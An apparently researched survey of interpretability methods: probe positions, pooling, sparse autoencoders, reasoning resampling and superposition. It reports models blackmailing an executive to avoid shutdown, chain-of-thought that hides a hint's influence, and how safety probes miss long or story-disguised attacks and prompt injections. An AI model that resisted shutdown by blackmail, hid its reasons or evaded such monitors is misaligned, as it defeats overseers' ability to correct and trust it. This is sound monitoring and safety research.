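Models often store information about a word or phrase at other positions in the text. Tigges and colleagues, in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), found that models partly collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks. For example, attention can move the sentiment of a clause to the comma that follows it. Deleting the sentiment direction only at commas made a model markedly worse at classifying film reviews, so the model was using the sentiment stored there.

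Names and long words show a related pattern. Meta's Llama-2-7B has no single token for "northeastern", so it receives the word as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht and colleagues trained probes to recover the current token and the ones just before it. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers at the last token of such words and of names like "Neil Young". The researchers take this as a sign that the model replaces the pieces with a representation of the whole. If so, "astern" is the place to look for the word's meaning, even though a probe for "ort" would fail there.

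Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared positions directly, using the spelling of words. They gave 16 open models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, a word either in a statement ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence") or in a prompt that asked for one of its properties ("The last letter of the word 'cat' is"). They tested linear probes on words held out from training. As a floor, they used the best accuracy a predictor could reach from cruder facts about the word, such as its length or its set of letters.

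In the sentence that contained no question, a probe could read the word's first, last and most frequent letters from its tokens with scores above this floor in all 16 models. Much of this information, including 73% of the last-letter signal, was already in the starting vectors. Almost none of the last-letter signal remained by the end of the sentence. When the prompt asked for the last letter, a signal appeared at the final token, where the model has to answer. In the later layers, this signal was much stronger in larger models. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe scored 26 points above the floor at the final token and 31 at the word. In the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it scored 43 points above the floor at the final token and 34 at the word.

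Probing only at the word would have been most misleading for word length. The length probe scored less than half a point above the floor at the word, but 38 points above the floor at the answer position when the prompt asked for the length and included three solved examples. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the model assembles the length at the answer position. For letters, they leave open whether the late signal reflects new computation, information gathered from several tokens, or a change of format that suits a linear probe.

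Even within a word, the best position can depend on which letter is being read. For the last letter, the word's last token scored 31 points above the floor, while an average over all the word's tokens scored 18 above it. The average did better for the first letter and the most frequent letter.

### Ranking positions with the J-lens

Finding the best place by trial and error is expensive. A full search trains a probe for every combination of layer and position, so 24 layers and 1,000 positions would require 24,000 probes, all with labelled examples. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose a shortcut that needs no labels, in a study they describe as work in progress. They add up the probabilities that the J-lens gives to all tokens related to a topic and take the logarithm:

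loudness = log Σ (J-lens probability of v), for every token v in the topic's word list

Suppose the topic is direction, and the lens gives "left" a probability of 0.3, "up" 0.1 and "→" 0.05. The total is 0.45 and the loudness is −0.8. At a position where the total is 0.001, the loudness is −6.9.

Dimofte and colleagues tested this on two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, as they navigated grids. Each grid was a block of text, 5 to 15 cells wide, that showed walls, a goal and the model's location. Before every step, the model wrote its reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right. To find out which move the model favoured at a given point, the researchers cut off its reasoning there and forced it to answer. The probe had to predict this forced answer from the activation at that token.

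They built the word lists by starting with a few words and adding others with similar spellings or related meanings, including translations. This produced 446 direction tokens for GPT-OSS and 643 for Qwen, many of them false matches. They then chose the layer with the highest average loudness, layer 15 in GPT-OSS and layer 27 in Qwen. At that layer, they kept the 20 loudest positions in each piece of GPT-OSS's reasoning and the 60 loudest for Qwen, which writes far more. For comparison, they also ranked positions with the logit lens and picked others at random.

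The table shows accuracy on held-out reasoning, averaged over the four moves so that guessing scores 0.25. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer.

| Model | Probe | Positions used for training | Tested on loudest by J-lens | Tested on loudest by logit lens | Tested on random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | linear | loudest by J-lens | 0.800 | 0.689 | 0.609 |
| GPT-OSS | linear | random | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.655 |
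| GPT-OSS | nonlinear | loudest by J-lens | 0.860 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| GPT-OSS | nonlinear | random | 0.818 | 0.765 | 0.721 |
| Qwen | linear | loudest by J-lens | 0.503 | 0.430 | 0.320 |
| Qwen | linear | random | 0.432 | 0.421 | 0.347 |
| Qwen | nonlinear | loudest by J-lens | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.346 |
| Qwen | nonlinear | random | 0.528 | 0.469 | 0.396 |

Every probe, including those trained on random positions, did best at the positions that the J-lens ranked loudest, so the advantage does not come from training and testing on the same kind of position. Training only on loud positions made probes worse at other positions. Loudness therefore seems more useful for deciding where to apply a probe than for choosing its training data.

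The choice of position mattered more than the choice of layer. Between layers 11 and 20 of GPT-OSS, the accuracy of linear probes on loud positions stayed between 0.795 and 0.818. Loud positions beat random ones by 0.12 to 0.16 at every layer tested. In both models, a linear probe on loud positions at layer 3, the earliest tested, did better than one on random positions at any layer. Loudness was less useful for choosing the layer. In GPT-OSS, another layer did slightly better than the loudest one, and picking a layer near the middle would have worked about as well.

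A probe's accuracy at reading the direction still rose with loudness after the researchers removed every token on the direction list, along with the two tokens on either side of it, so the effect doesn't come only from places where the model writes "left" or "up". Many of the loudest remaining tokens were coordinates, brackets and arrows from passages where the model traced a path, such as "(1,7) -> (2,7)". Loudness for words about the grid's layout did not predict how well a probe could read the direction, so the measure doesn't just pick out positions that are informative about everything.

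Another concern is that the forced answer comes from the model itself and may be easier to predict once the model has settled on it. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict a label taken from the grid, whether the goal was to the left or right. In GPT-OSS, the accuracy of a linear probe trained on loud positions rose from 0.60 on the quietest tenth of tokens to 0.91 on the loudest tenth, where chance is 0.5. This label still correlates with the next move, so the test does not distinguish a signal for the goal's location from one for the model's plan.

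The J-lens could not replace the probe because it could locate information about direction but not identify which direction it was. Taking the lens's highest-ranked move as the prediction gave an accuracy of 0.266 for GPT-OSS and 0.332 for Qwen at the layers with the strongest signal.

In a test on GPT-OSS that used one position per sentence, linear probes reached 0.606 when trained and tested on the loudest token, and 0.580 on the punctuation mark at the end of the sentence. But the probes trained on punctuation did poorly at other positions. This suggests that the end of a sentence holds some of the signal, but in a form that needs its own probe.

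These results cover only one kind of puzzle and one topic. The researchers had hoped to test a second topic, the contents of the grid's cells, but their probes could barely read it at any position. The Qwen results also come from only 52 held-out pieces of reasoning.

### Five ways to combine positions

Instead of choosing one position, a researcher can combine many, which is called pooling. Let hₜ be the activation at token t in a text of T tokens, and let sₜ = w · hₜ be the score that a linear probe with direction w gives it. The main options are:

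| Pooling | Score for the whole text |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_T |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T |
| Max | the largest of s₁, …, s_T |
| Rolling mean | the largest value of (sᵢ + … + sᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / k, over all windows of k tokens |
| Attention | Σₜ aₜ (v · hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ) |

In attention pooling, training adjusts two vectors: q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what it contributes.

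Consider a probe for risky requests and some invented texts of 1,000 tokens. Any token not mentioned scores 0.

| Text | Mean | Max | Rolling mean, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, every token scores 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky, one token scores 8 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Risky, ten tokens in a row score 8 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 |
| Risky, every token scores 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, one stray token scores 8 | 0.008 | 8 | 0.8 |

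The mean dilutes a single strong token, so the risky text scores 0.008, almost the same as a harmless text at 0. The max keeps the full 8, but it also gives 8 to the harmless text with a stray token, ranking it above the risky text in which every token scores 1. The mean ranks those two correctly. A rolling mean is a compromise that preserves a risky phrase but shrinks an isolated spike. No method in the table can distinguish a single risky token from a stray token with the same score.

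Noise is a bigger problem for the max in longer texts. Suppose one harmless token in 10,000 scores 8 by chance, independently of the others. A text of 100 tokens then has a 1% chance of containing such a token. At 10,000 tokens the chance is 63%, and at 100,000 the text is almost certain to contain one.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared these methods on Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes were meant to detect conversations in which the model's actions could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic prompts and tested them on other data, much of it from real conversations and medical records. Attention pooling, the mean, and a softmax variant that weights each token by its own score did best and differed little from one another. Probes that read only the last token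 did consistently poorly. The researchers suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, and the three best methods use every token. On one medical data set, where single words may reveal the stakes, the max and the rolling mean did nearly as well as those three.

Stray words and dilution affected even their attention probe. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people in the street got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary. In another prompt, the word "jammer" would have contributed a high score, but the probe put most of its weight on "research" and "purposes" and classified the prompt as low-stakes.

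### Probes for very long inputs

Attention pooling can in principle pick out the one token that matters, but in a long text that token can lose most of its weight because all the tokens share a fixed total. Suppose q · hₜ is 5 at a token whose contribution is 8, and both numbers are 0 at every other token. In a text of T tokens, that token's weight is exp(5) / (exp(5) + T − 1). At 100 tokens, its weight is 0.60 and the pooled score is 4.8. The score falls to 1.0 at 1,000 tokens and 0.01 at 100,000.

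Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, met this problem at Google DeepMind when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources, and also used short prompts to set the score at which a probe raises an alarm. Their harmless long inputs were mostly code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built long attacks similarly, placing a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code.

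They tried two main changes. The first, called MultiMax, replaces the attention weights with a maximum. A small network turns each activation hₜ into a vector yₜ, and several heads, each with its own vector vₕ, look for their highest-scoring token:

MultiMax score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ)

The other keeps attention but applies it within a sliding window of ten tokens, and takes the highest window score. For the window that ends at token t, the score is:

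Σⱼ aⱼ (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, for j = t − 9 to t

With the numbers from the example above, the strong token is weighted against only nine others, so it gets a weight of 0.94 and the window scores 7.5, however long the text is.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% |
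| Attention in ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The results follow the pattern of the invented texts. Averaging and ordinary attention missed nearly all long attacks, while a maximum over 20 heads caught them all but also flagged most harmless inputs. Ordinary attention raised no false alarms on long inputs, although Kramár and colleagues write that it "overtriggers" on them. The team chose the windowed probe for further experiments, and Google used the findings when it added probes to Gemini.

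Better pooling did not help with every kind of hard case. When the researchers had a model disguise attack requests as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% of them and ordinary attention missed 43%. Ordinary attention did very well on other data sets, where the test texts resembled the training texts.

### When one token does as well

The last token of a text can receive information from every token before it, so reading that token alone is sometimes enough. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared last-token, mean and max pooling in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They used two tasks, telling true answers from false ones and telling positive reviews from negative ones. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

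Reading the last token gave scores between 0.957 and 0.983. Max pooling was worse in all six combinations of model and task, by 0.04 to 0.10. The mean was slightly worse for true answers and slightly better for reviews, although none of its gains were statistically significant. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that averaging does no harm for reviews because a review's sentiment is spread over the whole text. The comparison is unfair to max pooling, however, because they fitted its direction to last tokens and then applied it to every token. The result shows that a probe fitted to one position may not work at others, as with the punctuation probes in the grid study. It does not show how well max pooling would do with a probe trained on all positions.

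Learned attention can also do worse than a plain average. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) replaced each activation with a list of its angular distances to the activations for 600 reference examples, to make probes that they could move between models. Attention pooling over these lists detected unsafe responses consistently less well than the mean did. Giving the rarer unsafe examples more weight in training narrowed the gap but did not close it. The two methods performed about equally well on ordinary activations, so the problem came from using attention on lists of distances.

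Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high stakes and sycophancy in a single model, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. Which tokens are pooled also matters. In one data set, formatting markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. The researchers excluded these markers because they were the same in risky and harmless prompts and diluted the signal. For deception, they pooled only the assistant's reply, because the instructions at the start of the prompt told the model whether to be honest and would have revealed the label.

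Pooling helps most when each token holds only a weak clue. Suppose a probe on any single token is right 55% of the time, independently of the other tokens. A majority vote over 101 tokens is then right about 84% of the time. In real models, activations at different tokens share much of their information, so the gain would usually be smaller.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, make this case for a model that forecasts world events. They write that pooling "recovers signal that no single position retains". They trained probes on the activations from the prompt and the model's reasoning to predict whether its forecast would turn out to be right. Their preferred method looks for pairs of properties that rise and fall together. For one pair of learned directions l and r, it computes:

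(1/T) Σₜ (l · hₜ)(r · hₜ)

A mean over tokens can completely miss how scores on two directions vary together. Suppose one text has two tokens that score (1, 1) and (−1, −1) on the two directions, and another has tokens that score (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both texts have a mean of (0, 0), but the product of the two scores averages 1 in the first text and −1 in the second.

This probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at ranking right forecasts above wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. But its probabilities were closer to the actual success rates, with an average gap of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. When the stated confidence was about 93%, the forecasts were right only 70% of the time.

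Sarfati and colleagues give the point about single positions as their reason for pooling. Their forecasting experiments compare pooled probes with each other and with the model's stated confidence, so they don't measure how much pooling improves on reading a single token. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the probes they selected using validation data read only the last token before the final answer. On new problems, the probe for the base model Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.894, versus 0.752 for a measure based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words.

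## Features and reasoning steps that span many tokens

A correct explanation of one token can miss what shapes the whole passage. Suppose a model has to work out how many binary digits a number has, and writes "Let me convert it to decimal first." Common phrasing may explain why "decimal" follows "to", but not why the model converted the number or whether it would otherwise have reached a different answer. A topic, a tone or a plan, such as a rhyme that a model picks before writing the line, can affect hundreds of tokens while contributing little to any one of them. Even probes that pool activations across tokens detect only properties that a researcher has already labelled.

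Some researchers train features to cover stretches of text longer than a single token. Others measure how much each sentence of a model's written reasoning changes the final answer.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about a text

A standard SAE treats the activation at each token as a separate example. Let xₜ be the activation at token t, zₜ its list of feature strengths, and D the matrix that turns this list into a reconstruction of the activation. Training minimises the average over tokens of:

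‖xₜ − D zₜ‖² + λ R(zₜ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. R is the penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths, and λ sets its weight.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this formula contains an assumption about language. Minimising it is the same as finding the most probable feature strengths given a prior belief about them. Because the penalty adds up token by token, that belief is:

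P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) · P(z₂) · … · P(z_T), with the same P at every position

Under this assumption, the features at one token give no information about those at the next, and describing the 500th token of a text takes as many features on average as describing the fifth. Suppose a single feature of strength 1 could describe ten tokens in a row. Its total penalty would be 10λ, the same as for ten different features of strength 1 that each describe one token, so the penalty does not favour using the single feature.

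Activations in real models don't fit this description. Lubana and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations of two language models at each position. The number rose steadily through the text, but barely changed in an artificial signal whose statistics stay constant. They also found that a combination of the previous 500 activations could account for up to 80% of an activation's variance. Even 500 unrelated vectors would account for about 22% of the variance of a random vector with 2,304 entries, the size used in Google's Gemma-2-2B, but the rest reflects real continuity between activations.

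An SAE can still find lasting features when its penalty rests on a wrong assumption, because using those features can reduce the reconstruction error. The main problem is the limit on how many features an SAE may use at once. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations vary in more directions than this limit allows, an accurate SAE must sometimes use different features for almost identical activations. A signal that changes smoothly in the model can then look like a series of features switching on and off.

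Temporal Feature Analysis, an alternative to standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs), splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier activations and a remainder, and requires only the remainder to be sparse. In a test on 50 synthetic stories with clear events, the predictable parts were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. Standard SAEs tended to group tokens by word instead, for instance putting every "and" together.

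They also report that the predictable part captures the correct reading of misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Only activations after "man" can show this, because the activations at "man" can't reflect the words that follow it.

### Three ways to train longer-lasting features

Three other papers each present a method that stays closer to the standard SAE: *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026).

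| Method | What changes in training | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | A fifth of the features must stay similar between neighbouring tokens | Probes on the features identify a text's subject better | Longer-range versions lose information about grammar |
| Persistent SAE | Each feature learns how fast its past activations fade | The slowest features track the subject without using labels | Slow features are harder to describe |
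| Turn-averaged SAE | The input is the mean activation over a whole turn of a conversation | Descriptions of a turn are more complete | Descriptions are less distinctive |

Temporal SAEs add a term to the training loss. Let zₜ hold the strengths of the chosen fifth of features at token t, and let s be the cosine similarity between two such lists. For each text in a training batch, the term is:

−log( exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(zₜ, zₜ₋₁ of text j) )

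The sum covers all texts in the batch, including the token's own. In a batch of three texts, a token with a similarity of 0.9 to its own neighbour and 0.1 to each of the other two has a loss of 0.64. If the features had the same values everywhere, all three similarities would be equal and the loss would be 1.10. Training therefore favours features that stay steady within a text and differ between texts.

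On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal SAE captured 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 76% for a standard one. Bhalla and colleagues trained probes on the features for a set of exam questions. The temporal features were clearly better than the standard ones for identifying a question's subject and which question a token came from, and about as good for parts of speech. The extra loss trains the features for something very close to identifying the question, so the result for subjects is stronger evidence. When they compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour, a small model's score for finding the right question rose by 11 points, but its parts-of-speech score fell by 10.

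Temporal SAEs require the researcher to decide in advance which features should last. Persistent SAEs leave this to training. Each feature j has a momentary activation aⱼ and a running state hⱼ, and the SAE rebuilds the model's activation from the states:

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ hⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

Training sets λⱼ, a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the penalty weight λ above. At λⱼ = 0.5, 0.1% of an activation's contribution remains after ten tokens, while at 0.99, 37% remains after a hundred. Luo and colleagues found that after training, most features faded quickly and a few lasted, and that reconstruction was about as good as in standard SAEs. A probe that used only the slowest features identified the current subject of a text almost as well as one whose features they had selected using subject labels. Slow features also became active more often at punctuation and conjunctions,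 which fits the earlier finding that models collect information at commas.

Luo and colleagues also tested their features on prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They trained a probe at the end of the suspicious text and applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the best signal at first, but fell towards chance with distance, while slow features kept a clearer signal. This is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't show that the model still holds the information, because a persistent SAE has its own memory and can preserve a signal that has vanished from the model's activations. Luo and colleagues think that both this memory and fresh activations of the same features contribute to the lasting signal. When they pushed the monitoring model's activations along the slow features' directions, its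 judgement of whether an injection had occurred changed more than when they pushed along other features' directions.

Bhalla and colleagues reported that, in temporal SAEs on the small model Pythia-160M, the features meant to last changed more smoothly than the rest. Luo and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a temporal SAE on a version of the same model. The two studies agree on Gemma.

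The simplest change is the turn-averaged SAE, an ordinary SAE that Der and colleagues trained on activations averaged over each turn of a conversation. In one turn, a chatbot claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, when the answer is 88. The active turn-level features included one that an AI model had labelled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". The token-level features covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake. Der and colleagues chose this example by hand, and the label could be misleading. If most answers to such puzzles in the data were wrong, a feature that responds to any answer, right or wrong, might receive the same label.

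They also ran larger tests with an AI judge. The judge chose turn-averaged features as the more complete description of a turn in 87.9% of comparisons. When it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the feature descriptions, it succeeded 73.9% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95.0% with the most strongly active token-level features. The 87.9% figure depends heavily on the judge's set-up. In a separate check, turn-averaged features won 83.1% of comparisons under the chosen set-up but only 49.1% when the researchers supplied the first words of the same judge's reply. Turn-averaged features also scored slightly higher for completeness on a measure based on text similarity.

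Averaging over a turn discards the order of events within it, but makes long texts manageable. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues calculate that an attribution graph over four layers would start from about 5,000 possible nodes instead of 128,000.

### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before answering. Every new token depends on the text so far, so the written reasoning is part of the computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue that methods for analysing a single run of the network are too fine-grained for studying this reasoning, and they analyse it sentence by sentence instead.

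An older way to measure a sentence's importance is to force an answer before and after it, as in the grid study, and compare. This gives no credit to a sentence that sets up a calculation, because the answer doesn't change until the model has done the calculation. Bogdan and colleagues let the model finish instead:

1. Cut the reasoning just before sentence S. Let the model continue to a final answer 100 times, writing a new sentence in place of S each time.
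2. Cut it just after S, and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from S. A separate model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median in the data.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If P(a) is the share of answer a when a different sentence replaces S, and Q(a) is its share when S stays, then:

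importance of S = Σₐ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Here is an example with made-up counts, for a problem where the model answers either 12 or 15.

| Continuations | Number | Answer 12 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S kept | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| S replaced, all | 100 | 56 | 44 |
| S replaced by a similar sentence | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| S replaced by a different sentence | 40 | 8 | 32 |

Across all 100 replacements, P is 0.56 for 12 and 0.44 for 15, so the importance is 0.56 log(0.56/0.80) + 0.44 log(0.44/0.20) = 0.15. But in 60 of those continuations, the model wrote nearly the same sentence again, so they show little about what happens without it. Across the other 40, P is 0.20 for 12 and 0.80 for 15, and the importance rises to 0.83.

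### Which sentences mattered

Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each, averaging 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that went back on an earlier step, had the largest effect on the answer. Calculations made up a third of all sentences but had less effect. The older method of forcing an answer instead ranked calculations highest.

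For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five base-16 digits need four binary digits each, for a total of 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so it needs only three. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal, which leads it to 419,430 and then to the right answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at sentence 13, because the remaining steps usually follow once the model has switched methods. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show this rise, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

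The same method can measure effects on later sentences. In another problem, the model wrote that a difference seemed quite large. This made the model 32 percentage points more likely to next go through every step again.

The ranking held for a second model on the same ten problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, supports it only in part. The researchers used 180 mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, and generated 50 continuations from each step. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the probability of the eventual answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were fairly rare, and in correct solutions, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to be consequential, as in the earlier work. But when the smallest model used its long reasoning mode, calculations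 also ranked high.

Du and colleagues also found that this mode raised from 24% to 61% the share of responses that were likely, from the first step onward, to end in the right answer. Because the model still reasons to the end in this measurement, a high starting value means that it reliably reaches the right answer, though it may need the reasoning to do so. This is a weaker result than their description of these problems as "effectively solved before the response begins".

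### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is deleted, a model can soon express the same idea again. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample each time the idea reappears. They define the idea's resilience as the number of rounds needed before it stops reappearing, and they calculate importance using only continuations in which it never returns.

Macar and colleagues applied this method to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning often mentions their own survival. In four models, sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They conclude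 that statements about survival are probably more of a rationalisation than a cause, but they don't treat this as definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models.

The result for planning sentences follows partly from the method, because a continuation that never mentions threatening to reveal the affair will seldom end in that threat. Selecting continuations by their content also selects for whatever else led to that content, so this measure is less like a clean experiment than the original one. The self-preservation finding is less affected by this problem, since a model can easily blackmail someone without writing about its own survival.

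Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns, written by hand or taken from another model or another chain of thought, and these had little effect on the final decision. The effects were much larger when the model itself generated many candidate sentences at that point and the researchers picked one with the intended meaning. In some cases, blackmail stopped entirely. A model tends to ignore or correct text that it would not have written, so an experiment with handwritten edits can make its reasoning seem less important than it is.

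### The limits of resampling

The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. At 100 continuations for each of 144 sentences, one chain of thought takes 14,400 continuations. If each is about as long as the rest of the original, the model has to write some 30 million tokens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, propose a method that needs less computation because it generates no new text. They delete one sentence at a time, run the model once over what remains, and record how the probability of every later sentence changes. On school-level mathematics, this predicted the effects of removing sentences up to 15–30% better than a method from *Thought Anchors* that blocks attention to a sentence. But it measures what made the model write these particular sentences, so it can't show whether the model would have reached the same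 answer by another route. Each deletion also creates a text that the model might never have produced.

Resampling gives imprecise estimates when few of the replacement sentences differ in meaning from the original. If only five of 100 differ, each one shifts the estimated share of an answer by 20 percentage points. The test for a difference in meaning is also crude. Sentence vectors mostly reflect the subject, so "the total is 19" and "the total is 20" may count as the same sentence even though they lead to different answers.

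Reading a solution does not reliably show which sentences affect the final answer. Du and colleagues compare two sentences from one solution to a geometry problem. "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on the probability of the final answer. "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A" raised it from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a wrong sign. AI judges that read the whole solution identified consequential steps more often than a simple baseline, but far less reliably than the noise in the measurements allowed.

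Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, report that a model's activations are a better guide to which reasoning steps are important than the text is. They called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. Probes on activations averaged over each step's tokens distinguished important steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy, while an AI judge given the full text reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that the models' internal representation of importance doesn't surface in the text. Yet a model computes its activations from the text, so the information must be there in some form. Probes on one model's activations could also predict which steps were important for another model. The judge's low accuracy shows that importance is hard to see in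 the text, but the probes may be detecting information that any capable model computes when it processes the solution.

Experiments with hints give better evidence that written reasoning can leave out a cause. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a note saying that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. For 40 questions, they selected a chain of thought that ended in that answer without mentioning the note. They then copied its first few sentences into a prompt without the note, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually, so the sentences together changed the answer, but a search for a single decisive one would have found little. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

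Resampling also can't show which parts of the network carry a sentence's influence forward. Bogdan and colleagues looked for attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and found that these heads attended more to sentences that state plans, express uncertainty or check something. Removing 128 of these heads made no significant difference to the model's accuracy. Removing 512 of them, out of the model's 1,920 heads, lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while removing 512 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 37%.

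## Single neurons, attention heads and learned features as units of explanation

To trace a computation through the network, researchers first have to choose which parts to describe it with, usually neurons, attention heads or learned features. They have at times treated each of these as having a single meaning, and this has caused problems for all three. In 2026, though, several studies made a serious case that the field had given up on neurons too early.

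### How two neurons can hold three features

Superposition is the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, and a small example shows how it would work. Take two neurons whose activations can be positive or negative, and three features: French, computer code and rhyme. Only two directions at right angles fit in two dimensions, but there is room for three that lie 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), rhyme = (−0.5, −0.87)

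Each direction has length 1. To get the overlap between two of them, multiply them entry by entry and add up. For French and code, this gives:

1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5

The other two pairs also overlap by −0.5, while directions at right angles would overlap by 0. A later component can test for a feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction in the same way and setting negative results to zero.

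| Present in the text | Activations of the two neurons | Result for French | Result for code | Result for rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| French and code | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. Two at once come through at half strength, and all three cancel out, so this kind of storage works well only for features that rarely occur together. Larger networks have more room. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03, so the space can hold far more than 1,000 features with little interference.

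Neither neuron in the example has a single meaning. The first outputs −0.5 for both code and rhyme, so you can't tell from its output alone which is present.

The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. If two neurons had to store only two features, the network could use the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These are orthogonal, yet both neurons respond to both features. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single concept that the researcher does not recognise. Comments on the post give the example of entropy, which rises when two gases mix and in many other situations that look unrelated to anyone who has never heard of it.

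### Why the strongest examples mislead

The standard way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run the model on many texts and read the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for neuron 221 in BERT's final layer. The top sentences suggested one meaning in a Wikipedia-based question-answering data set of 58,645 sentences, another in a second data set, and a third in a collection of books. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a clear explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

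Other neurons behaved the same way. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, reports that the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four data sets. BERT's activations for sentences also clustered by data set, so each data set showed only part of what a neuron could respond to. However, the survey also reports that some directions in BERT's activations kept the same meaning across data sets.

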